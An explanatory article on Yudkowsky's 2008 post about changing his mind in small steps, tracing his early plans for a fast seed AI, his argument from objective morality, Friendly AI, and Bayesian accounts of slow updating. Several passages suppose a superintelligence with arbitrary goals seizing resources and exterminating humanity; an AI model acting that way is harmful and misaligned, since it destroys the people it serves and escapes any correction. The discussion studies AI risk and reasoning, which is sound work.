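# Yudkowsky's "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth": slow, partial changes of mind

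## What Yudkowsky believed about AI and morality, and how he gave it up

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published on 24 September 2008. It recounts how he gave up beliefs about AI and morality that he had held since his teens. Each time he met an objection, he conceded a little but kept the plan of action that the old beliefs had supported. The title compares this to a rearguard action, in which troops fight to cover a retreat. He thinks he would have done better to admit one large mistake at once. His case raises the general question of when changing one's mind in small steps is sound and when it protects an error. It is unusually good to study because mailing-list archives preserve much of what he thought at the time, so readers don't have to take the memoir on trust.

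Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, so he was seventeen when the story begins and twenty-three when it ends. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit originally called the Singularity Institute. In 2008 he was writing almost daily for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts later moved to LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking that he founded in 2009. In autumn 2008 he ran a series about his own intellectual history, and the index page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017) lists this post as the seventh of twelve. The post drew little discussion. The archive at GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows eight comments on it, compared with 36 on the previous day's post and 47 on the next day's.

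Throughout the series, Yudkowsky refers to his past selves in the third person with a year attached, such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". This lets him report an old belief without endorsing it, and it keeps the reader asking what changed between one year and the next. He was doing this well before he wrote the memoir. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a mailing-list message from June 2002, he describes a moral theory as the best that "Yudkowsky-2001" could come up with.

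### As fast as possible

In the 1990s Yudkowsky argued about the Singularity on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996) he announced a web page containing an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he divided problems into those that people had to solve before the Singularity and those they could leave to the superhuman minds, or "Powers". He left the Powers the questions of whether the Singularity would be a good thing and whether they would be ethical. He wrote that "almost certainly" and "of course" were good enough answers for the time being.

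*That Tiny Note of Discord*, posted on 23 September 2008, describes the belief behind this confidence. Eliezer1997 held that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. On that view, nobody needs to design a superintelligence's morality, and every method of building one is worth trying at once.

Yudkowsky's early plan was less uniform than the memoir makes it look. In December 1996 he put AI last in his list of practical priorities, behind human intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology and faster computers, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI. By *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), AI was his first choice, specifically a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself to become more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

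Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at molecular scale, to produce weapons that could sterilize the Earth. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Den Otter, 1999) quotes his estimates from that March: humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, a self-improving AI would most realistically arrive in 2020, and nanotechnological war would come before 2015. By those estimates, the war would come before the AI unless somebody sped up the AI. He did not claim to know what the AI would do afterwards, but he wrote in *Re: purpose of AIs* (December 1999) that it was "probably better" than leaving human minds in charge until they blew themselves up. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) he described humanity's role in the cosmos as becoming or creating its successors.

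### The "formal" argument

In *Re: Subjective Morality* (January 1999), Yudkowsky set out a philosophy he called Externalism, which held that morality is a fact independent of any observer, that nobody yet knows what it is, and that it is probably as strange as quantum physics. A day later, in the same thread, he added that he did not necessarily believe in objective morality, but that his best course was to act as if it existed. He had an argument for this that he considered formal.

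A version of it appears in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he gives "life is meaningless" a moderate probability and then remarks that the possibility cancels out of any decision about where to put one's effort. He spelled out the steps for the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)* (February 1999). Take an AI that starts with no goals. Either some goal has a value other than zero, with unknown probability *p*, or all goals have zero value. In the second case every action is worth the same. In ordinary notation, the expected worth of an action *a* is

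*p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

where V(*a*) is what the action is worth supposing that something matters. The second term vanishes. The factor *p* multiplies every option alike, so it cannot change which option comes out best, provided that it is above zero. The AI can therefore act as if life has meaning without having to believe it, and so can its programmer.

The arithmetic is fine, but the division into two cases is flawed, as Dan Fabulich, a member of the list, saw almost immediately. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) objected that goals might have value to one agent and none to another. His own goals were real to him, and a universe without objective meaning would not reduce their value to zero. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, the AI might correctly rate the result as good and he might correctly rate it as bad, in which case he ought not to support building it. He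 concluded that subjective value does not drop out of the equation.

Nine years later Yudkowsky described the flaw in a similar way. Without noticing it, he had equated "right" with "universally compelling argument", meaning an argument that would move any mind. The equation is clear in the January 1999 exchange, where he offers "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence) as a definition of objective morality. Under that definition, if superintelligences do not converge on anything, then nothing is right and the death of everyone does not matter. But a person can believe that killing everyone is wrong and also accept that some possible mind would be unmoved by that fact. Yudkowsky had classed that possibility as "meaningless" and dropped it from consideration.

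Yudkowsky did not concede the point at the time. He replied to Fabulich the same day that the criticized section was out of date and that he had "decoupled" his goal system from objective morality. The AI would merely assume that one option was most correct, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This does little to address the worry that the choice most correct to the AI will be to take someone apart. The reply is an early example of what Yudkowsky later called repair, finding a new justification for an old plan.

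### A fallback for a meaningless universe

In the memoir, the change begins in 2000, when Yudkowsky asked himself whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He first reasoned that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting people's preferences. He then saw that people with this preference would have a reason to oppose his project now and back one that respected their wishes. That conflict would get in the way of the good outcome if life did have meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins would regret having paid for.

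This is very close to Fabulich's objection of the year before, though the memoir does not mention Fabulich and Yudkowsky may well have reached it on his own. He saw it as a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory and tried to fix it with a fallback morality, a set of goals for the AI to follow if it found no objective ones. By his account, his motive mattered much less than the work itself, which made him think for the first time about how to specify a morality for a machine.

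His messages from the autumn of 2000 fit this well. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (September 2000) he said his goal system now covered both the existence and the nonexistence of objective morality. If there is an objective morality, he wrote, the programmers' initial suggestions "will get junked anyway". Two days later, in the light of his recent messages, a list member writing as xgl corrected a summary of Yudkowsky's views in which xgl had taken objective ethics for granted. The following week, in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky said he now believed an AI could have default goals in case there was no "meaning of life", which he had not believed two years earlier.

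The fallback grew into a near-book-length treatise, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he launched on 15 June 2001. "Friendly AI" was his term for an AI designed to have goals that are good for people. He writes there that the negative consequences of failure are "arbitrarily large". He also has a skeptic describe an AI that, when asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. But he answers that an AI that fully understood human judgements of friendliness might need no design compromises.

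So by 2001 he had dropped the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. The effect on his plans was small.

| | Around 1999 | In 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of the AI | It will find the right ones itself | Programmers must supply a fallback |
| Who builds it | An open-source project feeding a worldwide AI industry | A private team at the Singularity Institute |
| Timing | Before nanotechnological war | As soon as possible |
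| Readiness | Begin with the best idea available | Begin coding once there is money |
| Sharing of research | Full openness | Openness still the ideal |
| Government regulation | Oppose it or evade it | Oppose it |

Most of the right-hand column comes from Yudkowsky's recollection, and the documents support a good deal of it. The contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* marks both regulation and relinquishment (the voluntary abandonment of a technology) with a minus sign. In September 2000 he wrote that, if he had to, he could produce a complete set of instructions for a world-managing AI "RIGHT NOW" by taking some dangerous shortcuts. There is less evidence for openness. The institute had already moved away from open-source development, although Yudkowsky did publish his design work and ask for comments.

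The move away from open source is the one concession on strategy that Yudkowsky grants Eliezer2001 in the memoir. He explained the move in a note at the head of *The Plan to Singularity*, added between July 2000 and April 2001. He now thought that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so a small private team might be enough. If the problem turned out harder, the old strategy would still be a valid fallback. He did not give safety as a reason. He may have had reasons he did not write down, but if the stated reason was the real one, the discovery that AI could be dangerous changed his strategy even less than he remembered.

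### The optimization process

Yudkowsky gave up the plan because of an idea about what intelligence does, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening*. In the 1990s he had declined to define intelligence at all because, as *My Best and Worst Mistake* explains, AI researchers tended to pick a narrow definition, build something simple that met it and declare success. In 2002 he was writing a paper on how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that was neither. The device was a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, and so forced whatever earlier events would lead to it.

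He generalized from these three examples. Evolution, human thought and the imaginary device were all optimization processes, which steer the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An intelligent machine of this kind contains a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery steers towards different outcomes, and nothing in it directs it towards what is right. He could now see how a superintelligence would devote itself to making paperclips. In 2001 he had not been sure that one could, and he had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution.

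Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have wiped out humanity to no purpose. It would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The formal argument suggests this would happen because an AI that acts as if some unidentified goal has value will gather whatever would serve almost any goal. If it never identifies the goal, it never has a use for what it has gathered.

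In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this realization to late 2002 and says that he then stopped, a response he calls "halt, melt, and catch fire". He told himself that he was not ready and did not know how to build such a system. He gives several reasons for not having said so in 2001. Anyone in the field who admitted to being unready to write code lost standing, and he shared that attitude. Above all, he had never felt that failure was possible. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had grown up thinking of the future as indestructible.

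### How far to trust the memoir

Yudkowsky warns readers that he is not sure in what order the events happened, "let alone what year". He writes that he can hardly bear to reread his old work and that people who were present have already corrected him once. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* recalls that most of this happened about a year earlier, and remembers being relieved to see "CAFAI", evidently *Creating Friendly AI*, in late 2000 or early 2001. The formal launch was in June 2001, but earlier versions had already circulated.

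The commenter's account of when Yudkowsky began to take Friendly AI seriously is more accurate than the memoir's. According to the memoir, he also never said outright that he had been wrong. But in a public message of 6 November 2000, he admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as his default assumption, and said he had since got over this. He was admitting that he had neglected the problem, and did not address his rush to build an AI.

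Yudkowsky's dates for the later stages are more reliable. In June 2002 he was still writing about what to do "absent an objective morality", while assuring readers that Friendliness could also handle the case where one exists. But the same message sets a stricter standard than one would expect from the memoir's Eliezer2001. It says that if you cannot build something eternal and optimal, you should not build something eternal. The collapse that autumn was probably less sudden than it felt, and Yudkowsky himself describes unspoken doubts that had been piling up behind a dam.

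The later book edition of the post changes some terms but not the argument. In the 2008 original, Yudkowsky's younger self announces that the Singularity Institute will start coding as soon as it has enough money. The book calls the organization "MIRI", a name it did not yet have in 2001, and replaces "the Singularity" with "the intelligence explosion".

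## How small concessions can protect a mistaken plan

Yudkowsky tells the story to explain why a large change in his beliefs made so little difference to what he intended to do. He doesn't set the explanation out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. A person with a fallback plan can afford to doubt a belief that was too frightening to doubt before.
2. The doubt can then grow gradually. The person can admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, then a 20% chance.
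3. No single increase is big enough to suggest that the plan needs a big change.
4. Between one increase and the next, the person has time to repair the justification for the plan.
5. So the person may still be following the plan after giving up the belief that first recommended it.

Yudkowsky rightly presents the ability to doubt as a good thing. Once he had Friendly AI as a contingency plan, he could question his metaethics (his view of what makes moral claims true) without feeling that the world would end if he was wrong. The problem is that he changed his mind in steps that were too small.

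In principle, it shouldn't matter whether a person changes their mind in small steps or one large one, because whether a plan is worth following depends on how likely its assumptions are now. As a made-up example, let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill everyone, and suppose that hurrying avoids every other danger. Humanity's chance of survival is then 1 − *q*. Suppose also that studying the problem for longer would halve the risk from the AI but add a 5% risk of a nanotechnological war in the meantime. The chance of survival with the longer study is roughly 1 − *q*/2 − 0.05. Hurrying is better if *q* is below 10%, and taking longer is better if it is above. Someone whose estimate of *q* rises from zero to 10% and then to 20% has as much reason to slow down as someone whose estimate jumps straight to 20%.

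So the argument assumes that people reconsider their plans when something jolts them, but tend not to notice when a slowly changing probability passes the point at which the plan should change. Yudkowsky's only evidence for this is his own case, but the assumption is plausible. Reviewing a whole plan is a lot of work, so nobody does it after every small change of opinion, and hardly anyone works out in advance where that point is.

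Yudkowsky also had trouble seeing an alternative to his plan. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he complains that people trying to build a general AI recognized only two respectable positions, having code and being ready to write it. They had no accepted way to say that they meant to build one, did not yet know how, and were working on what they did not know. If the only options are to hurry or to leave the world to nanotechnology, hurrying can look right even to someone with serious doubts. Yudkowsky estimated in 1999 that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, and by that estimate a 20% chance that the AI would be deadly might seem well worth taking. In the made-up example, the doubt changes the plan only because studying the problem is one of the choices.

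Yudkowsky names two motives for repairing a mistaken plan. People have an instinct to preserve their existing strategies, which stops them from thrashing around and wasting resources. They also have an instinct to defend any position they have argued for in public, because being wrong is humiliating. He thinks both influenced him only gently, and that this was enough to do the damage. The fear of humiliation can't have been overwhelming, since in November 2000 he told a public mailing list that he had been cavalier about Friendly AI. But that admission required little of him, because he could make it and still go on with the project.

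### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky had been giving this warning since at least 2006, when he published a list of twelve virtues of rationality. Under the third, lightness, he tells readers to surrender to the truth as quickly as they can. He warns them against a "rearguard retreat", in which they yield to the evidence only when forced and feel cheated each time. Under the tenth, precision, he writes that each piece of evidence should shift a belief by exactly the right amount. The two pieces of advice are compatible if he means that people should quickly move all the way to the belief the evidence supports, whether the change is large or small, but not if he means that large changes are generally better than small ones.

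In *The Importance of Saying “Oops”* (2007), Yudkowsky told a short version of his own story without revealing what his mistake had been. He had grown up on popular science and science fiction, which taught him that a good thinker gives up a cherished idea once there is enough evidence against it. He thinks this taught him to concede eventually, but not quickly. Looking back, he saw that he had made a series of minimal concessions, each time realizing as little of his mistake as he could.

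Yudkowsky's main example is Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. He had just read a history of its collapse and was struck that the executives never admitted a large mistake. When a failure became so bad that they had to change a policy, they regretted that such a good idea hadn't worked out and asked how to keep the loss off the balance sheet. Even after the bankruptcy, Jeff Skilling, who had briefly been chief executive, told Congress that Enron had been a great company. Yudkowsky concludes that people who admit only small local errors will make only small local changes.

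Enron isn't a very good match for Yudkowsky's own case. Executives who hide losses may know exactly how large the losses are, and then the problem is dishonesty towards other people. Yudkowsky published his reasoning and seems to have believed it. The 2008 post is more interesting because it describes how someone can honestly try to change his mind, partly succeed, and still end up defending the old plan.

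### The line of retreat

Earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky had recommended the practice that he says slowed him down, which was to plan what you would do if a belief were false before considering whether it is. *Leave a Line of Retreat* begins with a woman who told him she rejected cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, because the soul wouldn't stay with the frozen body. He suggested that she first imagine a world without souls and work out what she would do there. She might find that she could simply sign up for cryonics. The title comes from Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy an escape route.

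Yudkowsky's more everyday example is a person who fears losing their job. They should first calculate how long their savings would last, look at the local job market and plan what to do next, after which they will be better able to judge how likely the layoff is. Yudkowsky hopes that imagining an unwelcome possibility takes less courage than estimating its probability, and that imagining it first makes the estimate easier. He adds that this only works for people honest enough to accept the unwelcome idea as a premise and ask how they would really respond, because the natural impulse is to list reasons why it can't be true.

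By this standard, Yudkowsky prepared only half of a line of retreat in 2000 and 2001. He had decided what an AI should do if life turned out to be meaningless, but he does not seem to have asked what he should do himself if a superintelligence would not automatically do what was right. An honest answer would have been alarming, since most of the methods he had wanted to try would then have been deadly. The person worried about a layoff plans for life without the job, but Yudkowsky's plan in case his metaethics was wrong was to carry on building the AI with an extra component.

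The fallback therefore made Yudkowsky's metaethics easier to doubt, but it also made the doubt seem less urgent, because he already had something in place in case he was wrong. He describes both effects, and agrees with any reader who thinks his younger self was too slow. The summary of the post in the LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* includes only the good effect, that the line of retreat let him "move gradually towards better ideas". This is accurate, but somebody who read only the summary would probably think the post recommends gradual change.

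Yudkowsky might not have changed his mind at all without the fallback. When Dan Fabulich made a good objection to the formal argument in 1999, Yudkowsky had no fallback, and he patched the argument the same day. By his own account, the fallback got him to think technically about an AI's goals, where previously he had looked for reasons not to. Two years of that presumably helped him see in 2002 that the same machinery could serve any goal. But the final insight came while he was writing about evolution and inventing a device for a story, and he might have reached it anyway. One case can't settle the question, but it seems likely that the fallback sped up the change in his beliefs, and that his mistake was to accept it as a substitute for changing his plan.

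Yudkowsky still approved of setting up lines of retreat. In July 2008, before explaining his new metaethics, he wrote a post that, according to the LessWrong Wiki, discusses the ones he had set up for his readers.

### Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire

Yudkowsky thinks the right response in 2001 was to "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire". The phrase is a variation on an old programmers' joke about an instruction that makes a computer stop for good. The post has only a couple of sentences on how to do this, and he says he needs to write more about it. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a July 2008 post he links to, lets the reader fill in much more of the method.

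The process starts when a person discovers that a foundational assumption is flawed. In 2001 this was the assumption that AI could not be dangerous. The person then pauses, stops relying on every belief that depends on the assumption, and tries to rethink the whole matter. Yudkowsky compares the effort to what a religious adult has to do on first noticing that God doesn't exist.

You can stop relying on a belief without rejecting it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who no longer believe that God wrote the Bible but still think it full of indispensable ethical wisdom. He tells them to doubt what they took from it, but warns them against just believing the opposite. Similarly, he says in *Guardians of the Truth* that a broken computer may just need a new power cord, so its failure doesn't show that every part is bad.

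You can also readopt a belief after the review, or exempt it, if there is enough evidence for it from elsewhere. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists now have so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream is irrelevant. Yudkowsky warns, however, that if you lose faith in a source and then find that all the ideas it gave you were right anyway, you should be extremely suspicious.

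The procedure's weak point is that it starts only after a shock. Yudkowsky knew in 2000 that something was wrong with his theory, but he took it for a small flaw rather than a problem with its foundations. If small steps prevent the shock, a person who waits for one before stopping will never stop. It would probably be safer to ask, after any change of belief about something important, which plans depended on the old belief.

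A dramatic confession doesn't count as stopping either. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls persuading another would-be AI builder that safety mattered, who then lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. When Yudkowsky saw his own mistake in late 2002, he avoided saying this because it would have flattered his sense of importance. He also avoided consoling himself with the thought that he had never had any code to run. He thought he had to change his plans.

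The post contains one case that can be used to test the procedure. In 2001, after discovering that AI could be dangerous, Yudkowsky went back over his old arguments that governments can't successfully ban or control new technologies. He gives this as his example of what he did when he should have stopped. In 2008 he still considered those arguments more or less correct, so it may look as if stopping would have gained him nothing.

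Yudkowsky's arguments against regulation were only reasons to expect it to go badly. That was enough while he assumed that any progress towards superintelligence was good, because leaving AI unregulated then seemed harmless. Once he accepted that AI could be dangerous, he also needed reasons to expect that scientists and private companies would do better, and by 2008 he thought that many of his hopes for them had been equally wrongheaded. Rehearsing the arguments in 2001 was a mistake even if every one of them was sound, because they did not bear on whether his own project was safe. They are the sort of early belief that he tells other people to be suspicious of, but he declines to go into the details, so it is harder to know how thoroughly he had re-examined them by 2008.

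### When keeping the old strategy is reasonable

A commenter on the post suggested in 2008 that people may have an instinct to preserve their strategies because doing so often works. A new fact doesn't usually force anyone to abandon their whole set of beliefs. The commenter wondered whether facts that do are more common for abstract issues.

This is a fair objection to the slogan that cracking is good and repair is bad. It is a weaker objection to Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire, which Yudkowsky reserves for failures in the foundations. Most new facts don't affect the foundations, so a person who follows his advice will usually keep their strategy too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), even argues that people whose evidence has deteriorated over time should keep the beliefs that their earlier, better evidence supported, since dropping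 them would foreseeably make their beliefs less accurate. But losing evidence is different from discovering that it was never good, and Yudkowsky had discovered a flaw in his reasons for thinking AI was safe.

The suggestion about abstract issues seems right, though perhaps because errors there last longer. A shopkeeper with a bad strategy finds out by losing money. Nobody in 2001 could build a superintelligence to see what it did, and on Yudkowsky's later view there would have been no second test. People learn that old strategies often work mainly from areas of life where they notice when a strategy fails.

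Someone fighting a rearguard action does update, though it is easy to confuse this with refusing to update. Yudkowsky encourages the confusion when he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he "hadn't been updating" for six years. He means that he hadn't changed what he was doing. He had updated in the usual sense of changing his credences, and by 2001 he had changed his mind about whether AI could be dangerous and whether its programmers had to give it goals. Asking him whether he was open to changing his mind would not have exposed the problem, because he could have truthfully said yes and given examples.

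The pattern also differs from the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. Yudkowsky's reasons in 2001 were about the future. He thought time was running out, and a stranger who had put nothing into the project might have agreed with him. The standard remedy for sunk costs is to ignore the past and consider only the future, which would not have helped Yudkowsky because he was mistaken about the future.

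Lakatos (1968) offers a closer parallel from the philosophy of science. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he argues that scientists routinely protect their central theories from refutation and are often right to. A research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters agree not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, covering matters such as the positions of planets and how telescopes work. When a prediction fails, scientists revise these hypotheses and keep the core.

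Lakatos's example is an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer proposes that an unknown small planet is pulling it off course, calculates where that planet must be and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope finds nothing, the astronomer proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If there is no cloud, the astronomer suggests that the theory behind the satellite's instruments may be wrong. Lakatos considers this patching legitimate, despite its resemblance to a rearguard action, because each patch gives the astronomer something new to look for. Every new version of the theory has to predict more than the version before, and at least some of the new predictions have to come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives Marxism as his contrasting case. Marxists had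 predicted that the working class would become poorer, and when living standards rose they explained this afterwards with a theory of imperialism.

Yudkowsky's fallback morality looks more like the Marxist patch than the Newtonian one. It let the plan stand whether or not there was an objective morality, and it gave him nothing new to check. In his defence, it is hard to see what anyone could have checked at the time. Working on the patch also eventually led him to ideas that overturned the plan, which is more than Lakatos would expect of a degenerating programme.

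The comparison is limited because Lakatos was writing about theories, and Yudkowsky was defending a plan of action. If the hidden planet doesn't exist, the astronomer has only wasted a satellite, so persisting does little harm. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades after they noticed that Mercury's orbit did not fit it, and he stressed that they dropped it only when Einstein offered something better. It is less clear whether he thought scientists must always wait for a replacement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would have allowed people to give up Marxism without one. The case for waiting is much weaker when a plan is dangerous. An astronomer who drops Newton's theory without a replacement can no longer predict where the planets will be, while someone who stops work on a dangerous machine mainly loses time. In 2001, however,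 Yudkowsky believed that humanity was short of time.

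## When is changing one's mind by small steps a mistake?

Thirteen months before he published the memoir, Yudkowsky told his readers to change their minds by small steps. In *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007) he argues that a good theory can survive some contrary evidence, so nobody needs to explain every piece of it away. For example, a coin that lands heads 95% of the time will come up tails about once in twenty tosses. He says someone who finds "gently contrary evidence" should lower their credence a little and wait for more evidence. If the theory is true, their credence will soon rise again. This sounds a lot like the habit he later blamed for keeping him on a mistaken course.

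However, the advice is about weak evidence, and a commenter on the post calculated how much even coin flips can differ in strength as evidence. If the only alternative is that the coin is fair, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 95% theory by 1.9, and each tail divides them by ten. A tail should therefore change one's mind much more than a head. Yudkowsky also writes that when contrary evidence keeps arriving, a person may eventually realize which way it is moving their belief, and should then drop the belief without making excuses.

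### Conservation of expected evidence

Both the small steps and the sudden drop follow from a rule that Yudkowsky explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

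where P(H|E) is the credence in H after seeing E.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a plan is safe and is about to test it. A safe plan fails the test 2% of the time and an unsafe one 72% of the time, so they should expect a 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 9% chance of failure. A failure is 36 times as likely if the plan is unsafe, so it would change the odds of safety from 9:1 to 9:36 and lower their confidence to 20%. A pass would raise it to about 97%. The average of 20% and 97%, weighted by the chances of a failure and a pass, is the original 90%.

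If the plan fails, the person's credence should fall to 20% at once. They break the rule if they announce 80% that day, 70% a week later and 60% the week after, without learning anything more. Anyone who has noticed the pattern will expect 50% next, and if the person expects it too, they should already have lowered their credence.

The same fall can be correct in stages if the evidence arrives in stages. Suppose there are four independent findings, two of them twice as likely if the plan is unsafe and two of them three times as likely. Their combined strength is 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36, and they would lower credence in the plan's safety from 90% to 82%, 69%, 43% and finally 20%. After two findings, someone who is updating honestly looks almost the same as someone who is stalling. An observer can tell them apart only by knowing what evidence each of them had, and when.

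Finding a new justification after each setback does more damage than stalling. Suppose a third person meets the same four findings, but after each one thinks of a new justification that restores their credence to 90%. No single finding can take them below 75%, so they may never feel that the plan is in trouble. They end at 90%, though the evidence supports 20%.

A credence can also fall steadily for good reason when nothing seems to be happening. In *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines waiting for an event that, if it is coming, has a 1% chance each day of producing an early sign. If nothing else produces the sign, each day without one multiplies the odds of the event by 0.99, so the odds halve about every 70 days, as does the credence once it is low. Christiano points out that this will look like sluggish updating. But at a credence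 of 10%, there is one chance in a thousand that the sign will appear tomorrow and raise the credence to 100%. Otherwise the credence falls to 9.91%, so its expected value tomorrow is still 10%.

People can predict which way their belief will probably change, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average out to zero. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. They will pass a sign after one mile only if there is no waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will find no sign and this will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and it will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%.

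The rule also limits how likely someone can think it is that a doubt will grow. If a credence *p* has a chance *c* of later reaching *x* times *p*, the average later credence is at least *c* × *x* × *p*. That can't be more than *p*, so *c* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone with a 10% doubt can think it as likely as not that the doubt will reach 20%, but someone with a 1% doubt should give that at most a 5% chance. So it isn't unusual for one doubt to double, but a person whose doubts keep growing tenfold, on one subject after another, has been starting too low.

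Carlsmith found an error of this kind in his own work. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at about 8% if such AI arrived. He realized that he expected to be much more frightened at that point than an 8% risk would warrant, and concluded that the 5% was too low. He could correct the estimate before the AI arrived because he already knew roughly how he would react.

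Carlsmith also suggests that people should usually expect new evidence to move them towards whatever they now think is true, so someone who thinks a danger is unlikely but keeps getting more worried should be suspicious of their starting point. Yudkowsky's doubts about his early plan fit this pattern, since they grew for at least two years and hardly ever shrank. The waterfall example shows that the pattern isn't conclusive. Carlsmith adds that nobody should stick to an old estimate for the sake of consistency, and that it is better to say "oops" and change it.

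### Credences and plans

A person can get every credence right and still follow a bad plan. Suppose that success is worth 1, a disaster costs 9 and stopping is worth 0. If the chance of disaster is *d*, going ahead is worth

(1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × 9 = 1 − 10*d*.

The plan is worth following only while *d* is below 10%. At 5% it is worth 0.5, and at 20% it is worth −1, a loss as large as the gain from a guaranteed success. If being wrong means disaster, a person who admits to a 10% chance of having been wrong is conceding that the plan is worth nothing, and they should have stopped by the time they admit to 20%.

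With stakes like these, slow updating does little harm, provided that people act on what they say. Someone whose confidence that the plan is safe should have fallen to 20%, but who announces 80%, still admits a 20% chance of disaster, which is enough to stop the plan. But if a disaster means a loss of only 1, going ahead is worth 1 − 2*d*, and the plan makes sense until the chance of disaster reaches 50%. The same person would then carry on while announcing 80%, 70% and 60% confidence, although the evidence already supports an 80% chance of disaster. Slow updating is dangerous when the chance of disaster that should stop the plan lies between the chance a person admits and the chance the evidence supports.

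Yudkowsky's own threshold in 2001 would have been higher than 10%, though it is hard to say how much higher, because he thought that waiting could be fatal and so stopping was worth less than 0 to him. Even if he changed his mind by the right amount each time, writing down a figure beforehand would have let him notice when his doubts crossed it.

### Reputation and slow reporting

People may also change their minds slowly to protect their reputations. Christiano imagines Bob, who in January gives a 75% chance of a recession that summer. By February Bob believes the chance is 50%, which is what Alice has been saying. If he keeps saying 75%, he still has an even chance of looking smarter than her. If he says 50%, he gives up the credit he would get if his first forecast turned out well. Others will judge him on both months' forecasts, so he does best to say something in between, perhaps 70%.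 Anyone who understands this incentive will expect him to go lower after he moves from 75% to 70%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Bob is being dishonest, because he believes 50% but says 70%. Mowshowitz thinks a person who cares only about how others judge him would go further, avoiding clear statements and trying to destroy records of old ones. He recalls a financial firm that told him on his first day that it would fire anyone it caught lying, even about a probability.

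A reviewer on LessWrong thought that Mowshowitz had misread Christiano, who expected the incentive to work mostly through unconscious bias. Bob may say 70% because he has come to believe 70%. The reviewer seems to be right about what Christiano meant. This affects the remedy, because a threat to fire liars won't do much to influence someone who believes what he says, as Yudkowsky apparently did in 2001. Christiano also warns against punishing people for updating slowly, because they may respond by not updating at all. Such a policy would also punish honest people who are waiting for a rare sign.

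A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply proposed scoring Bob every day as if he had just repeated his latest forecast. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule of this kind, which a large forecasting tournament used from 2011 to 2015. On a question with two possible answers, the daily penalty was 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. If Bob believes 50%, he expects a daily penalty of 0.50 if he says 50% and 0.58 if he says 70%. He can't improve his January score by stalling in February, so he has no reason to stall unless he cares about something besides the score.

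### Do people move too little or too much?

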